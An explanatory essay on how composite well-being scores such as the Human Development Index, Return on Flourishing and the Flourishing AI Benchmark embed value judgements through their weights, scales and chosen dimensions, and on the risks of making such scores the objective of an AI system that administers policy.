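# The Risks of Measuring Human or Societal Values with a Single Score in a System Run by AI

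## What a composite score is and how an AI system would use one

A composite score, or composite index, is a single number that combines measurements of several things. The best known is the Human Development Index, which merges life expectancy, schooling and income into one figure for each country. Others cover subjects from governance to the environment. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, cites a review that found more than 160 composite scores. Governments and newspapers mostly use them to compare countries and to follow them over time.

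In an AI-administered system, AI makes or largely determines decisions about allocation and policy for an institution or economy. The AI needs a goal for these decisions, and some researchers propose using a composite score of human well-being. People disagree about what belongs in such a score and about how much of one good thing makes up for the loss of another. The score's designers have to settle these disagreements before the system starts work, and the system then applies their choices in every decision it makes.

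### Building a score

Suppose a regional government has one grant and wants to give it to the worse off of two towns, Alder and Birch. Its statisticians first choose the score's dimensions, the aspects of life it is meant to cover, and settle on health and income. The score therefore leaves out schooling, clean air and friendship, however much the residents care about them.

Next they choose indicators, the quantities they will measure to represent each dimension, such as life expectancy for health and average annual income per person for income. Life expectancy is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly, and it doesn't show how many years people live with back pain or depression. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns builders that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to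 two thirds of their time.

Years and dollars can't be added together, so the statisticians have to normalise the indicators, or rescale them to a common range, usually 0 to 1. The popular min-max method subtracts the lowest value on the scale from each figure, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values. Here the statisticians set the health scale at 60 to 90 years and the income scale at $10,000 to $60,000. Alder's life expectancy of 84 becomes (84 − 60) ÷ 30, or 0.8.

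Each dimension then gets a weight, which sets how much it counts in the formula. The statisticians see no reason to favour either dimension, so they give each a weight of 0.5. They multiply each rescaled figure by its weight and add the results.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 84 years | 75 years |
| Average income | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Health, rescaled | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Income, rescaled | 0.3 | 0.7 |
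| Score with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Birch comes out ahead, so Alder gets the grant.

The formula also sets an implied trade-off, which is the amount of one dimension that offsets the loss of one unit of another. One year of life expectancy is a thirtieth of the health scale, and a thirtieth of the income scale is $1,667. With equal weights, the score stays the same if a town loses a year of life expectancy and gains $1,667 in average annual income. Nobody in the example chose this figure, which results from where the two scales begin and end and from the decision to weight them equally.

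Other reasonable choices reverse the result. A health weight of 0.6 puts Alder ahead by 0.60 to 0.58 and raises the price of a year of life expectancy to $2,500. Or the statisticians might keep equal weights and extend the top of the income scale to $110,000, perhaps because incomes in a rich suburb elsewhere in the region would otherwise exceed the maximum. This moves the scores further than the change of weights did. Alder now leads by 0.475 to 0.425, and a year of life expectancy is worth $3,333. The European Commission handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weighting is still weighting. It also notes that builders usually think of a weight as the importance of a dimension, but in a formula that adds, the weight works as a rate of exchange, as it does in this example.

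So far the statisticians have used town averages. Suppose that Alder's residents all live much alike, while Birch has a richer half and a poorer half of equal size. In the richer half, people live to 81 on $60,000 a year, which gives a score of 0.85. In the poorer half, they live to 69 on $30,000, which gives 0.35. Birch's plain average is still 0.60. If the government counts the poorer half twice, on the grounds that a gain matters more to people who have less, Birch's score drops to 0.52, below Alder's 0.55, and the grant goes to Birch. Choosing weights for health and income doesn't settle whether to count the poorer half twice, because that is a question about fairness between people.

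A careful builder would add checks. The handbook's ten steps include filling gaps in the data and recalculating the score under different assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. In this example it would, and an honest publisher would tell readers so, but a grant still has to be awarded even when the ranking is unreliable.

### Three uses of the same number

The harm a badly chosen weight can do depends on how people use the score. A score that is only published as a description mainly informs debate. A reader in Alder who thinks health deserves more weight can look up the two components, recalculate the score and write to the newspaper. Amartya Sen, the economist who helped to create the Human Development Index, meant it to work this way. In Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*, he calls the index "a kind of appetizer" to the many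 tables in the report that carries it. But many readers look no further than the index. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) observed that country rankings attract the press while the variables and weights behind them rarely get the same scrutiny, and he suspected that many users regard the rankings as scientific.

A score becomes a target when officials' budgets or reputations depend on it. World Bank staff grade the policies and institutions of borrowing countries in four clusters, and Ravallion found two composite scores built from these grades. One weights the clusters equally and appeared to be used only for presentation. The Bank used the other to allocate cheap loans among poor countries. That score gave a weight of 0.68 to the governance cluster, 0.24 to the mean of the other three, and the rest to the Bank's assessment of the country's loan portfolio.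 A finance minister who wanted more of these loans had a reason to work on budget management before gender equality or trade policy, regardless of what the country needed most.

Targets distort how officials direct their effort, but officials still use their own judgement. They can notice when a policy would raise the score but do harm, and refuse it. They also have limited time, so they will overlook most of the odd trade-offs that a formula permits.

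The third use, as an objective function, removes that layer. An objective function is the quantity an AI system is built or trained to maximise. Suppose a company offers to open a plant in Birch that would add $2,000 to average income but, through pollution, take a year off life expectancy. Under the original formula the score rises by about 0.003, because $2,000 is more than the $1,667 needed to offset a lost year of life. Newspaper readers would not learn of so small a change, and a mayor with a target might still turn the company away. A system that maximises the score would accept this offer and every similar one it could find, so the implied trade-off, which began as a by-product of the scales, would become the town's policy on pollution.

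Researchers have already built working versions in simulation. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes an artificial economy in which AI agents earn income and an AI planner sets their taxes. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The planner's measure of success was equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with an untaxed free market, the planner raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent, and multiplying those two changes gives a gain of roughly 31 percent. Someone who cared much more about productivity than equality could consider the same result a loss.

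A follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), also ran the planner on a second objective, a sum of individual utilities that gives more weight to people on lower incomes. The planner adjusted its tax schedule to whichever definition of social welfare the researchers had picked. The paper presents this flexibility as an advantage, and it is, because the method does not lock its users into a single view of what a good society is. The flexibility also makes it clear that people decide what counts as better before the AI finds the taxes.

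*LLM Economist* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a language model as the planner. The model's tax schedule scored 93 percent higher on social welfare than a baseline modelled on US taxes, and a search that fine-tuned the model's schedule raised that figure to 114 percent. These results are impressive as optimisation, but they cannot count as evidence for the welfare measure, because the percentages were calculated using that same measure.

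### Convention and theory

A defender of single scores could reply that the Alder and Birch formula is a poor one and that economists know how to do better. Ravallion's distinction between two kinds of composite index partly supports this reply. In the first kind, theory constrains the builder. Gross domestic product (GDP), for example, adds up coal, haircuts and software using market prices as weights, and economic theory specifies when those weights are defensible (when markets are complete, competitive and undistorted) and what to correct when they are not. Ravallion adds that national income must still be discounted for inequality before it can serve as a measure of welfare. In the second kind, which he calls a "mashup index", the variables and weights are "moving parts" that the producer is free to set, within the limits of the data. He puts the Human Development Index in this second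 group.

Welfare economics offers a more ambitious theory-based number, the social welfare function. This is a rule that ranks states of society from the well-being of each person in them. The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, gives a standard form:

W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ) )^(1/(1−ρ))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the well-being of person i, and ρ (rho) is inequality aversion, which sets how much extra weight goes to people who are worse off. W is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. When ρ is 0, the formula is a plain average and Birch still scores 0.60. When ρ is 2, Birch falls to 0.50, so it counts as equal to a town where everyone's well-being is 0.50, and it ranks below Alder, which scores 0.55.

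A social welfare function has an advantage over a conventional index because its builders must choose a value of ρ and a definition of well-being, and people can then dispute both. Fleurbaey argues that builders who start from a list of domains, with no theory of the objective, end up taking their weights from convention or convenience. With a social welfare function, the relative weights on health and income can instead come from estimates of the population's preferences or from a participatory process, so a figure like $1,667 would at least reflect what some people want.

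Fleurbaey states that there is no consensus on how to compare one person's situation with another's or on how much priority the worse off deserve. He concludes that a pluralist society cannot agree on a single indicator.

He is just as doubtful that anyone can escape the problem by refusing to aggregate. Many critics of composite scores prefer a dashboard, a set of indicators reported side by side. He argues that officials who use a dashboard to make mutually consistent decisions must be ranking its dimensions somehow, and that a numerical objective function can represent that ranking. The argument is logically sound, and it means that whoever reads the dashboard still has to make the trade-offs. But it applies only to consistent decisions. An official can treat this year's pollution case differently from last year's after a public meeting, and it is not obvious that this is a defect.

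The makers of these numbers have often warned against the uses that followed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) recounts that in 1932, during the Great Depression, the US Senate directed the Commerce Department to estimate national income. In January 1934 it received a study managed by the economist Simon Kuznets. In passages quoted in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, Kuznets wrote that such estimates deal with matters at "the center of conflict of opposing social groups", and complained that users read welfare into a figure that does not measure it. Its successor, GDP, still became the headline measure of national success. The Human Development Index was created to compete with GDP. Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, had told Sen that the world needed "something as vulgar as GDP except concentrated on something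 meaningful like human life", according to Harvard Magazine. In 1990 the UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, published the first *Human Development Report*. The search for a successor to GDP has continued. In 2009 a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statistical offices supply the data for several different indexes. In May 2026 a United Nations expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, which EfD's *Beyond GDP* (2026) describes.

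### Return on Flourishing

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose measuring human flourishing and placing it directly in the objective functions of AI systems. They object that most AI systems optimise narrow stand-ins such as engagement, productivity or financial return. A more capable system will pursue its objective on a larger scale, so an error in the objective will do more damage. They also expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, could make production relatively abundant. The hard question would then be what the production is for, and their answer is human flourishing.

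Their framework has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Each is measured with both survey answers and data that institutions already collect. For example, spiritual well-being draws on people's own ratings of meaning and purpose and on participation in religious or contemplative practices, while planetary well-being draws on measures such as emissions and biodiversity. Ruan and Teubner belong to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and the framework extends an existing Harvard survey instrument. Because surveys are slow and expensive, the three want indicators that a company or a government can follow in real time. They acknowledge that these faster indicators can be ambiguous, since a rise in the use of support services may mean that people are doing worse or that help has become easier to get.

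Ruan and colleagues write total flourishing, F, in two ways. One adds up across people, F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the flourishing of person i and ωᵢ is an equity weight. The other adds up across dimensions:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The six terms are the six kinds of well-being in the order above, and their weights sum to 1 and represent society's preferences. The paper presents the second formula as an expansion of the first and uses the letter ω in both. This blurs the distinction, which mattered in Birch, between weighting people, which determines whose gains count for more, and weighting dimensions, which determines what kind of gain counts for more. The two formulas agree only if every person's flourishing is a weighted sum with the same six dimension weights, and if each dimension's figure already includes the equity weights. The first condition would give somebody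 who lives for their faith and cares little for money the same weights as a neighbour with the opposite priorities.

From F they derive Return on Flourishing, or RoF, by analogy with return on investment:

RoF = ΔF ÷ C

ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources invested. The expanded formula calculates ΔF by subtracting flourishing before the intervention from flourishing afterwards, although according to the text, the comparison should be with what would have happened without the intervention. That is a better test but much harder to run. Because RoF is a ratio, it can also rank a smaller programme above one that adds more flourishing, a problem familiar from investment appraisal. A programme that raises F by 0.02 for $1 million has twice the RoF of one that raises it by 0.10 for $10 million, but the second adds five times as much flourishing.

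The step that concerns AI most directly is the proposed objective:

R = αΠ + βF

Π (pi) is something AI systems already pursue, such as profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. In the paper, β approaches 1 under post-AGI abundance so that flourishing (F) becomes the dominant aim, but the formula does not guarantee this. If Π is measured in dollars of profit and F lies between 0 and 1, profit still dominates the result at β = 1 unless α is tiny. Presumably both terms are meant to share a scale and α is meant to shrink as β grows, but the paper does not set these conditions.

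Ruan and colleagues describe these equations as "normative and analytical representations" and state that nobody has calibrated the weights empirically or tested the framework in a field trial. They call for democratic specification and independent validation, and deny that RoF is a ready-made universal reward function. It would therefore be unfair to read the equations as a specification about to be deployed.

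They also warn that adding up the dimensions can let a large gain in one hide a serious loss in another. They therefore propose conditions for approving or scaling up an AI intervention. It should ordinarily go ahead only if its RoF is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise, no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand, and no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights, measures, time horizons and causal assumptions, and the intervention must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. The organisation deploying the AI should set the thresholds and weights with stakeholders rather than alone, and ethical and regulatory requirements apply. RoF is meant to serve as a decision aid, "not as an autonomous scalar objective".

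In an invented case, a service company brings generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, one business unit at a time, so that the units still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Output rises by 15 percent, errors fall by 12 percent and the project makes money, but the affected workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under RoF, the company cannot offset the workers' losses with the gains, so it has to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the productivity gains with workers, and then measure again.

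This improves considerably on maximising F and answers the most obvious objection to the weighted sum. But the safeguards apply to the people who approve a system and are not part of R. An AI that maximised R as written would keep the company's first design whenever the gains in profit and the other dimensions outweighed the workers' losses. Engineers could add the thresholds to the objective as constraints, but choosing a number for each would be a value judgement, like choosing a weight. Above the thresholds, the system would still trade one dimension for another at the rates the weights imply. Ruan and colleagues list constructing those weights among the problems that remain only partly solved, along with estimating changes in flourishing fast enough to use in an AI's objective function.

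## Choosing what the score counts

Anything Ruan and colleagues left off their list of six dimensions has a weight of zero. A system that maximised their F would accept any loss of political freedom in return for a tiny gain in income, unless the loss also lowered one of the six. Choosing the list therefore settles some very large trade-offs before anyone discusses weights.

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program, created the Harvard survey that their framework extends. He defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. Nobody can measure them all, so in *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017) he proposes two tests for what a survey should cover. People should generally value the thing as an end in itself, and nearly everyone should want it. He argues that five domains pass: happiness, physical and mental health, a sense of meaning,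 good character and close relationships. He then adds financial and material stability. It fails the first test because people want money mostly for what it secures, but the other five rarely last without it.

Instead of a list, VanderWeele considers asking people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, which would let each person give health, money or friendship whatever weight they liked. He grants that this may better summarise how people feel, but rejects it as a measure of flourishing because somebody can be satisfied with life and also "utterly depraved", friendless or dependent on narcotics. Many people would agree, but this is an ethical judgement that overrules the satisfied person's own view of their life. The survey questions contain more such judgements. One of the two on character asks whether people can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later, so somebody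 who prefers to live for the day scores lower on virtue.

His scheme treats religious community, like family, work and education, as a pathway rather than a domain. He argues that all four tend to raise people's scores in the listed domains.

### Adding faith to the list

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh domain, Faith and Spirituality, to the six and uses all seven as the basis for the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The benchmark tests how well AI models' answers support the user's flourishing. Three lists that trace back to the same Harvard work differ as follows.

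| | VanderWeele | Hilliard and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Yes | Yes | As emotional well-being |
| Health | Yes | Yes | As physical well-being |
| Meaning | Yes | Yes | Within spiritual well-being |
| Character | Yes | Yes | No separate dimension |
| Relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faith or spirituality | As a pathway | Yes | Yes |
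| The planet | No | No | Yes |
| Political freedom | No | No | No |

Hilliard and colleagues put 1,229 questions to 28 models. Some questions have a correct answer, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. Others are open, such as how to build good credit. AI judges, each playing an expert on one of seven dimensions, graded the open answers against 25 yes-or-no criteria. A judge could also grade answers to questions from other dimensions if it classed them as relevant, so advice on retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family could earn a mark for Relationships. Each dimension's score combines three marks, for its factual questions, its open questions and the relevant answers from other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, a kind of average that falls sharply when any one of them is low.

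OpenAI's o3 came first in these 2025 results with 72 out of 100, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and xAI's Grok 3 with 67. o3 scored between 66 and 88 on six of the dimensions but only 43 on Faith. Recalculating from the published dimension scores without Faith raises its total from 72 to 78. The ranking barely changes, because every model did badly on Faith, with scores from 26 to 43, and removing it raises all their totals by similar proportions. The top seven models keep their order, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops from eighth to tenth by margins so small that rounding could explain them.

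Someone who used the benchmark only to pick a model would therefore lose little by ignoring the dispute over faith. The dispute would matter more to a developer who trained a model to raise the score. Ten more points on Faith would add 2.2 points to o3's total, while ten more on Finances would add 1.1. The training would therefore do most to raise the Faith score, even though VanderWeele had left that dimension out.

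The three marks behind o3's score of 43 show what that push would involve. The model answered 74 percent of the factual questions about world religions correctly. It scored 43 for its open answers about faith and 25 for the answers on other subjects that the Faith judge graded. One of the 25 grading criteria rewards strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with the dimension. A model that explains religions accurately and leaves the decision to the user loses marks on that criterion, though plenty of people, including some believers, would prefer it.

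Hilliard and colleagues give two main reasons for adding the dimension. The first is that people with an active church community tend to do better across many areas of life, according to research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. This finding supports VanderWeele's treatment of religious community as a pathway at least as well as it supports making faith a separate dimension. If churchgoing makes people happier and healthier, the benefit already appears under Happiness and Health, and a separate Faith score counts it again.

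Their second reason is stronger. Millions of people regard their relationship with God as part of a good life, or as the whole point of one, and a measure that leaves it out does not describe what they want. VanderWeele largely agrees. In his 2017 paper he writes that a religious person would almost certainly include communion with God in flourishing, and in *Human Flourishing*, a later introduction to the Harvard programme's work, he calls spiritual well-being intrinsically important. He keeps it out of the core measure because religious traditions understand it so differently, and he doubts that a generic questionnaire captures what matters most to any of them. He would rather have separate measures for different religious communities, such as Christians and Muslims.

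VanderWeele presents his domains as common ground, not as a complete account of flourishing. That is a good defence of a survey, because readers can supply what is missing. It would be a much weaker defence of an AI system's objective, because a system that maximised only the common ground would give no weight to worship, which some people value above everything on the list. Adding a general Faith dimension doesn't make the list neutral either, because it scores atheists as though their lives lacked something.

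Gloo, the company that directed the research, also has an interest in what the benchmark measures. In *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, it describes itself as a technology platform for "the faith ecosystem". It sells AI products to churches and ministries, and a Gloo vice president has said that models the company tuned on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on the Faith dimension. That doesn't make the dimension wrong, but the company did choose one on which its own products do well.

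### The same seven names with different contents

Gloo has since revised the benchmark, and the revisions show how much the scores depend on what each dimension means. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 round with 20 models. An expert panel had found too many factual questions on subjects like faith and character, so the team cut the set from 1,229 questions to 807 and rebalanced it. On the new general version, o3 scored 84, up from 72, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59 to 74. The models and the seven headings were the same as before, so the revised test presumably accounts for most of the rise.

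The team then scored the models again with the same questions and averaging, but had the judges apply a Christian account of flourishing. That account is anchored in the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. Every model scored lower. The average fell from 78 to 61, with drops of 31 points on Faith, 21 on Happiness and only 5 on Health.

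In one published example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model answer suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and letting go of resentment for the sake of one's own healing. This scores poorly under the Christian criteria because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. An answer that cites Scripture, recommends prayer and presents forgiveness as something God asks of people scores well. Both answers are kind and encourage forgiveness, but they give it different purposes. Agreeing to measure "relationships" or "character" would not have settled which purpose is right.

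Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models follow what they call "Procedural Secularism", a habit of avoiding religious commitments and appealing to personal autonomy and the language of therapy. They are right that this is a moral position. But the 17-point drop describes only how the models answer by default, because the test did not ask for Christian answers, which the paper acknowledges the models can give on request. Believers can change a secular default with one sentence, so it disadvantages them less than a fixed objective would.

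The pattern persists in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (June 2026), which covers 36 models. They average 80 on Faith in the general version and 50 in the Christian one. The overall gap between the versions has narrowed, but Gloo warns that this may reflect a different mix of models or changes in the AI judges.

### Findings that contain a value judgement

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls research findings that depend on choices like these "mixed claims". In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she defines a mixed claim as a hypothesis that states an empirical relationship, usually a causal or statistical one, and contains at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement.

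"Attending religious services increases flourishing" is a mixed claim. Using VanderWeele's six domains, researchers can test it by following people over time to see whether those who attend become happier, healthier or more purposeful, and the answer could be no. If faith is added as a domain, attendance raises flourishing partly by definition, so the evidence for the claim gets stronger without any new data.

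Values enter every science when researchers choose a topic, decide which experiments are ethical or judge how much evidence is enough. Alexandrova argues that a definition of well-being, unlike that of an electron, also depends on a judgement about what is good for people, so careful method alone can't remove that judgement from the result.

Researchers could try to remove the value judgement by reporting only that attending services raises people's average answers to twelve questions, which anyone can check whatever they believe. But a health ministry has no reason to act on this finding until somebody adds that high answers to those questions are worth having. The rewording moves the judgement from the research paper to the ministry, where people may be less likely to notice it.

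Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, because without them researchers could say little about whether a policy makes lives better. She worries that researchers will impose their values on people who reject them, or fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. She asks them to state the judgement openly, find out whether people dispute it and, if they do, involve those affected in settling it. Skytland and colleagues state their judgement more openly than most builders of general measures, because they say whose account of flourishing they use and where it comes from.

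### Sen and Nussbaum on fixing a list

If every list contains value judgements, someone has to decide who may make them and how long they should stand. Two founders of the capability approach disagree about this. The approach, which began with Amartya Sen, assesses how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Sen considers income and reported happiness poor substitutes because people need different amounts of money to live equally well, and people who have long been deprived often learn to be content with little. The approach leaves open which capabilities matter most.

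Martha Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice has to specify which capabilities a society must protect. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argues that a theory which simply favours freedom can't guide justice, because some freedoms are trivial and others harmful. The freedom of businesses to pollute limits other people's freedom to live in a clean environment, and equality for women requires men to lose freedoms that custom has long given them. She defends a list of ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She wants governments to guarantee a minimum level of all ten, ideally in their constitutions, so that a majority can't bargain them away.

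Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004). He accepted lists made for a purpose, and had helped to make one for the Human Development Index, but he objected to "one predetermined canonical list" that theorists draw up without public discussion. One of his reasons is that priorities change with circumstances. In India in 1947, he wrote, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and to worry less about whether everybody could communicate across the country. After the internet spread, access to it became an important capability for all Indians. His other main reason is that public discussion can change people's understanding of what a capability is worth, and a list that comes entirely from theory leaves no room for this.

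Nussbaum and Sen disagree less than this suggests. Nussbaum describes her list as open to revision, and she words it abstractly so that each country can work out the details through its own legislature and courts. Sen never doubted that health and education belong on almost any list. They disagree mainly about which danger is worse. Nussbaum fears that without a firm list, powerful groups will decide that the needs of weaker ones don't count, and that open discussion will do too little to protect a woman whose community has taught her not to expect much. Sen fears that experts will set a fixed list that people would have changed if asked.

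Sen's objection is especially strong when an AI system maximises the score, because the system would keep using the list whether or not anyone reopened the discussion. Nussbaum's own list is of limited help to the designer of a composite score. She treats its ten capabilities as separate entitlements and holds that more of one cannot make up for falling short on another. A weighted sum of the ten would contradict her theory by letting a gain in one offset a shortfall in another.

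### What the data leave out

People who build a score often have to choose what it counts based on the data available rather than on principle. Hilliard and colleagues say that their mix of questions mainly reflects what was available in existing datasets. About 340 of their questions (28 percent) concern Character and roughly 55 (fewer than 5 percent) concern Happiness, yet the two count equally in the total.

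Availability also changed what Character means. Most of its questions come from a standard test that presents two short scenarios and asks in which one the narrator does something clearly wrong, explicitly by ordinary American moral standards as of 2020. Spotting such wrongs is a narrow part of virtue. The results have also been erratic. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual Character questions in the general version fell from 83 percent in December 2025 to 37 percent in June 2026, and Gloo now says it will look for better questions.

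Consulting the public does not remove the need to simplify. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project in which 30 community organisations helped to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the project turned their judgements into training data by majority vote. Many comparisons came out neutral, which could mean that the images were equally good, that they showed too little to judge or that people disagreed. A model trained to choose a winner can't distinguish these cases. Mushkani accepts that computers need simplified categories, but objects when designers present them as neutral, discard the disagreement and give the people affected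 no way to reopen the choice.

Some people are poorly represented in almost any available dataset. Suppose a woman in Birch, the richer of the two towns in the earlier example, leaves a job that pays $45,000 to look after her father at home. Birch's average income falls. Her father may be far more comfortable, but the score measures health only by life expectancy, which may not change. If she had kept her job and paid a stranger to do the same work, Birch's income would have included both wages. National income accounts also leave out most unpaid care. Time-use surveys could record her hours, but statistical offices run them far less often than they collect wage data. An AI system trying to raise Birch's score would have a reason to move carers like her into paid work, even where both carer and parent preferred care at home.

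People who are not yet born can't answer a survey or earn an income. If a factory in Birch used up the groundwater over forty years, the town's score would rise with the first wages and show no loss until the wells ran low. Ruan and colleagues try to address this with a planetary dimension in their framework, and they point out that studies of individuals routinely omit it, along with the spiritual dimension. Hilliard and colleagues exclude environmental effects from the scope of their benchmark. Even a planetary dimension can account for future people only through present measurements such as emissions, and someone has to decide how much today's residents should give up for future generations.

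Animals are left out for a different reason. The definition of human flourishing excludes them before anyone looks for data. Nussbaum's list includes living with concern for other species, but as a good for humans. In later work, she argues that animals have entitlements of their own. Adding a biodiversity indicator would not fix this, because it can show whether a species survives but not how a hen lives in a cage. If smaller cages made eggs cheaper and farms more profitable, the human dimensions could rise while the hens' suffering was not counted.

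A designer can fairly argue that a score doesn't have to include everything, because laws can protect what it leaves out, as laws against cruelty and pollution do in countries that pursue economic growth. This works as long as the laws constrain the AI system and someone has anticipated the harm.

### The Human Freedom Index

Political freedom appears on none of the three lists in the table, but it once had its own index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1991* introduced a Human Freedom Index a year after the first Human Development Index. The freedom index ranked 88 countries on 40 indicators, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress*. Mahbub ul Haq, the report's principal author, said that high levels of development were strongly associated with high levels of freedom.

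Governments now had an official United Nations ranking of how free their citizens were. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets, welcomed it. Its *U.N. Report Links World Poverty to Lack of Freedom* (1991) describes shock among poor countries, many of which were near the bottom. By the following spring, the think tank was accusing UNDP of watering down the index in its 1992 report (*U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development*, 1992). The ranking never became a lasting companion measure to the Human Development Index.

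Pressure from offended governments is a plausible explanation, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Heritage was a partisan observer with its own use for the ranking. Doubts about how to measure freedom could also have contributed. UNDP still valued freedom. In *Political freedom and human development* (1992), a chapter of the report that Heritage attacked, it wrote that if people are not free to choose, "the entire process becomes a mockery". The Human Development Index continued to combine health, schooling and income, so a government could close every newspaper in the country without lowering its score.

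## How formulas and weights set prices on health, schooling and income

A country's score on the Human Development Index (HDI) falls if life expectancy drops by a year, but not if the government closes every newspaper. The formula determines how much extra income would make up for the lost year, just as the formula for Alder and Birch set a price of $1,667. That price depends on the weights, the scales and the method of averaging the dimensions. UNDP changed its averaging method in 2010, and the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe fell to about fifty cents.

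### The formula before and after 2010

Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of three rescaled figures:

HDI = (health + schooling + income) ÷ 3

The old formula for the Human Development Index measured health on a scale from a life expectancy of 25 years to 85, bounds that UNDP fixed in the *Human Development Report 1994*. In the formula's last years, the schooling score combined adult literacy with enrolment, and the income score used the logarithm of GDP per person on a scale from $100 to $40,000. With a logarithm, equal percentage rises in income add equally to the score, so doubling an income of $1,000 adds as much as doubling $10,000.

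The old formula priced a year of life at roughly 10 percent of income in every country. One year was a sixtieth of the health scale, and a rise of about 10 percent in income added the same amount to the score. The formula therefore valued a year of life at $100 where the average income was $1,000 and at $3,000 where it was $30,000.

Critics objected that the arithmetic mean treats the three rescaled figures as perfect substitutes. A country could make up for a fall in its health figure with an equal rise in its schooling figure, however unhealthy its people already were. UNDP responded by switching to the geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root:

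HDI = (health × schooling × income)^(1/3)

With this formula, a gain counts for more in a dimension where the country does badly, and a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero.

Alder and Birch show why this appealed to people. With the arithmetic mean, a year of life expectancy is worth $1,667 of average income in both towns. With the geometric mean, it is worth about $2,333 in Birch, where people earn more but die younger, and about $625 in Alder, where people earn less but live longer. The polluting plant that would add $2,000 to average income and take a year off life expectancy now lowers Birch's score, so a system that maximised the score would reject it there. But it would accept the same plant in Alder.

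UNDP has adjusted the ends of the scales several times. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the current ones.

| Indicator | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling, for a child starting school now | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling, among adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per person, at 2021 prices | $100 | $75,000 |

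The schooling figure is the ordinary average of its two indicators, and the income figure still uses the logarithm of income. In its *Technical Notes* (2025), UNDP describes the lowest values as "natural zeros" and the highest as "aspirational targets".

### The price of a year of life

To derive the price of a year of life under the current formula, let L be life expectancy, y income per person and m the bottom of the income scale. In a geometric mean with equal weights, a small percentage fall in one component cancels an equal percentage rise in another, so comparing percentage changes is enough.

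The health figure is (L − 20) ÷ 65. Losing one year reduces it by the fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20).

The income figure is ln(y ÷ m) divided by a constant, where y is income and ln is the natural logarithm. A small gain in income, Δy, raises the figure by the fraction Δy ÷ (y × ln(y ÷ m)).

The score stays the same when the two fractions are equal, which gives:

Δy = y × ln(y ÷ m) ÷ (L − 20)

The formula includes neither schooling nor the top of the income scale. Income appears in it twice, so the price rises faster than income does. The table below applies the formula to an invented poor country and two real ones, using figures from UNDP's *Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

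| | Invented poor country | Costa Rica | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,000 | $23,417 | $56,612 |
| Life expectancy | 60 years | 80.8 years | 80.4 years |
| Price of a year of life | $58 | $2,101 | $5,941 |
| Price as a share of income | 5.8% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

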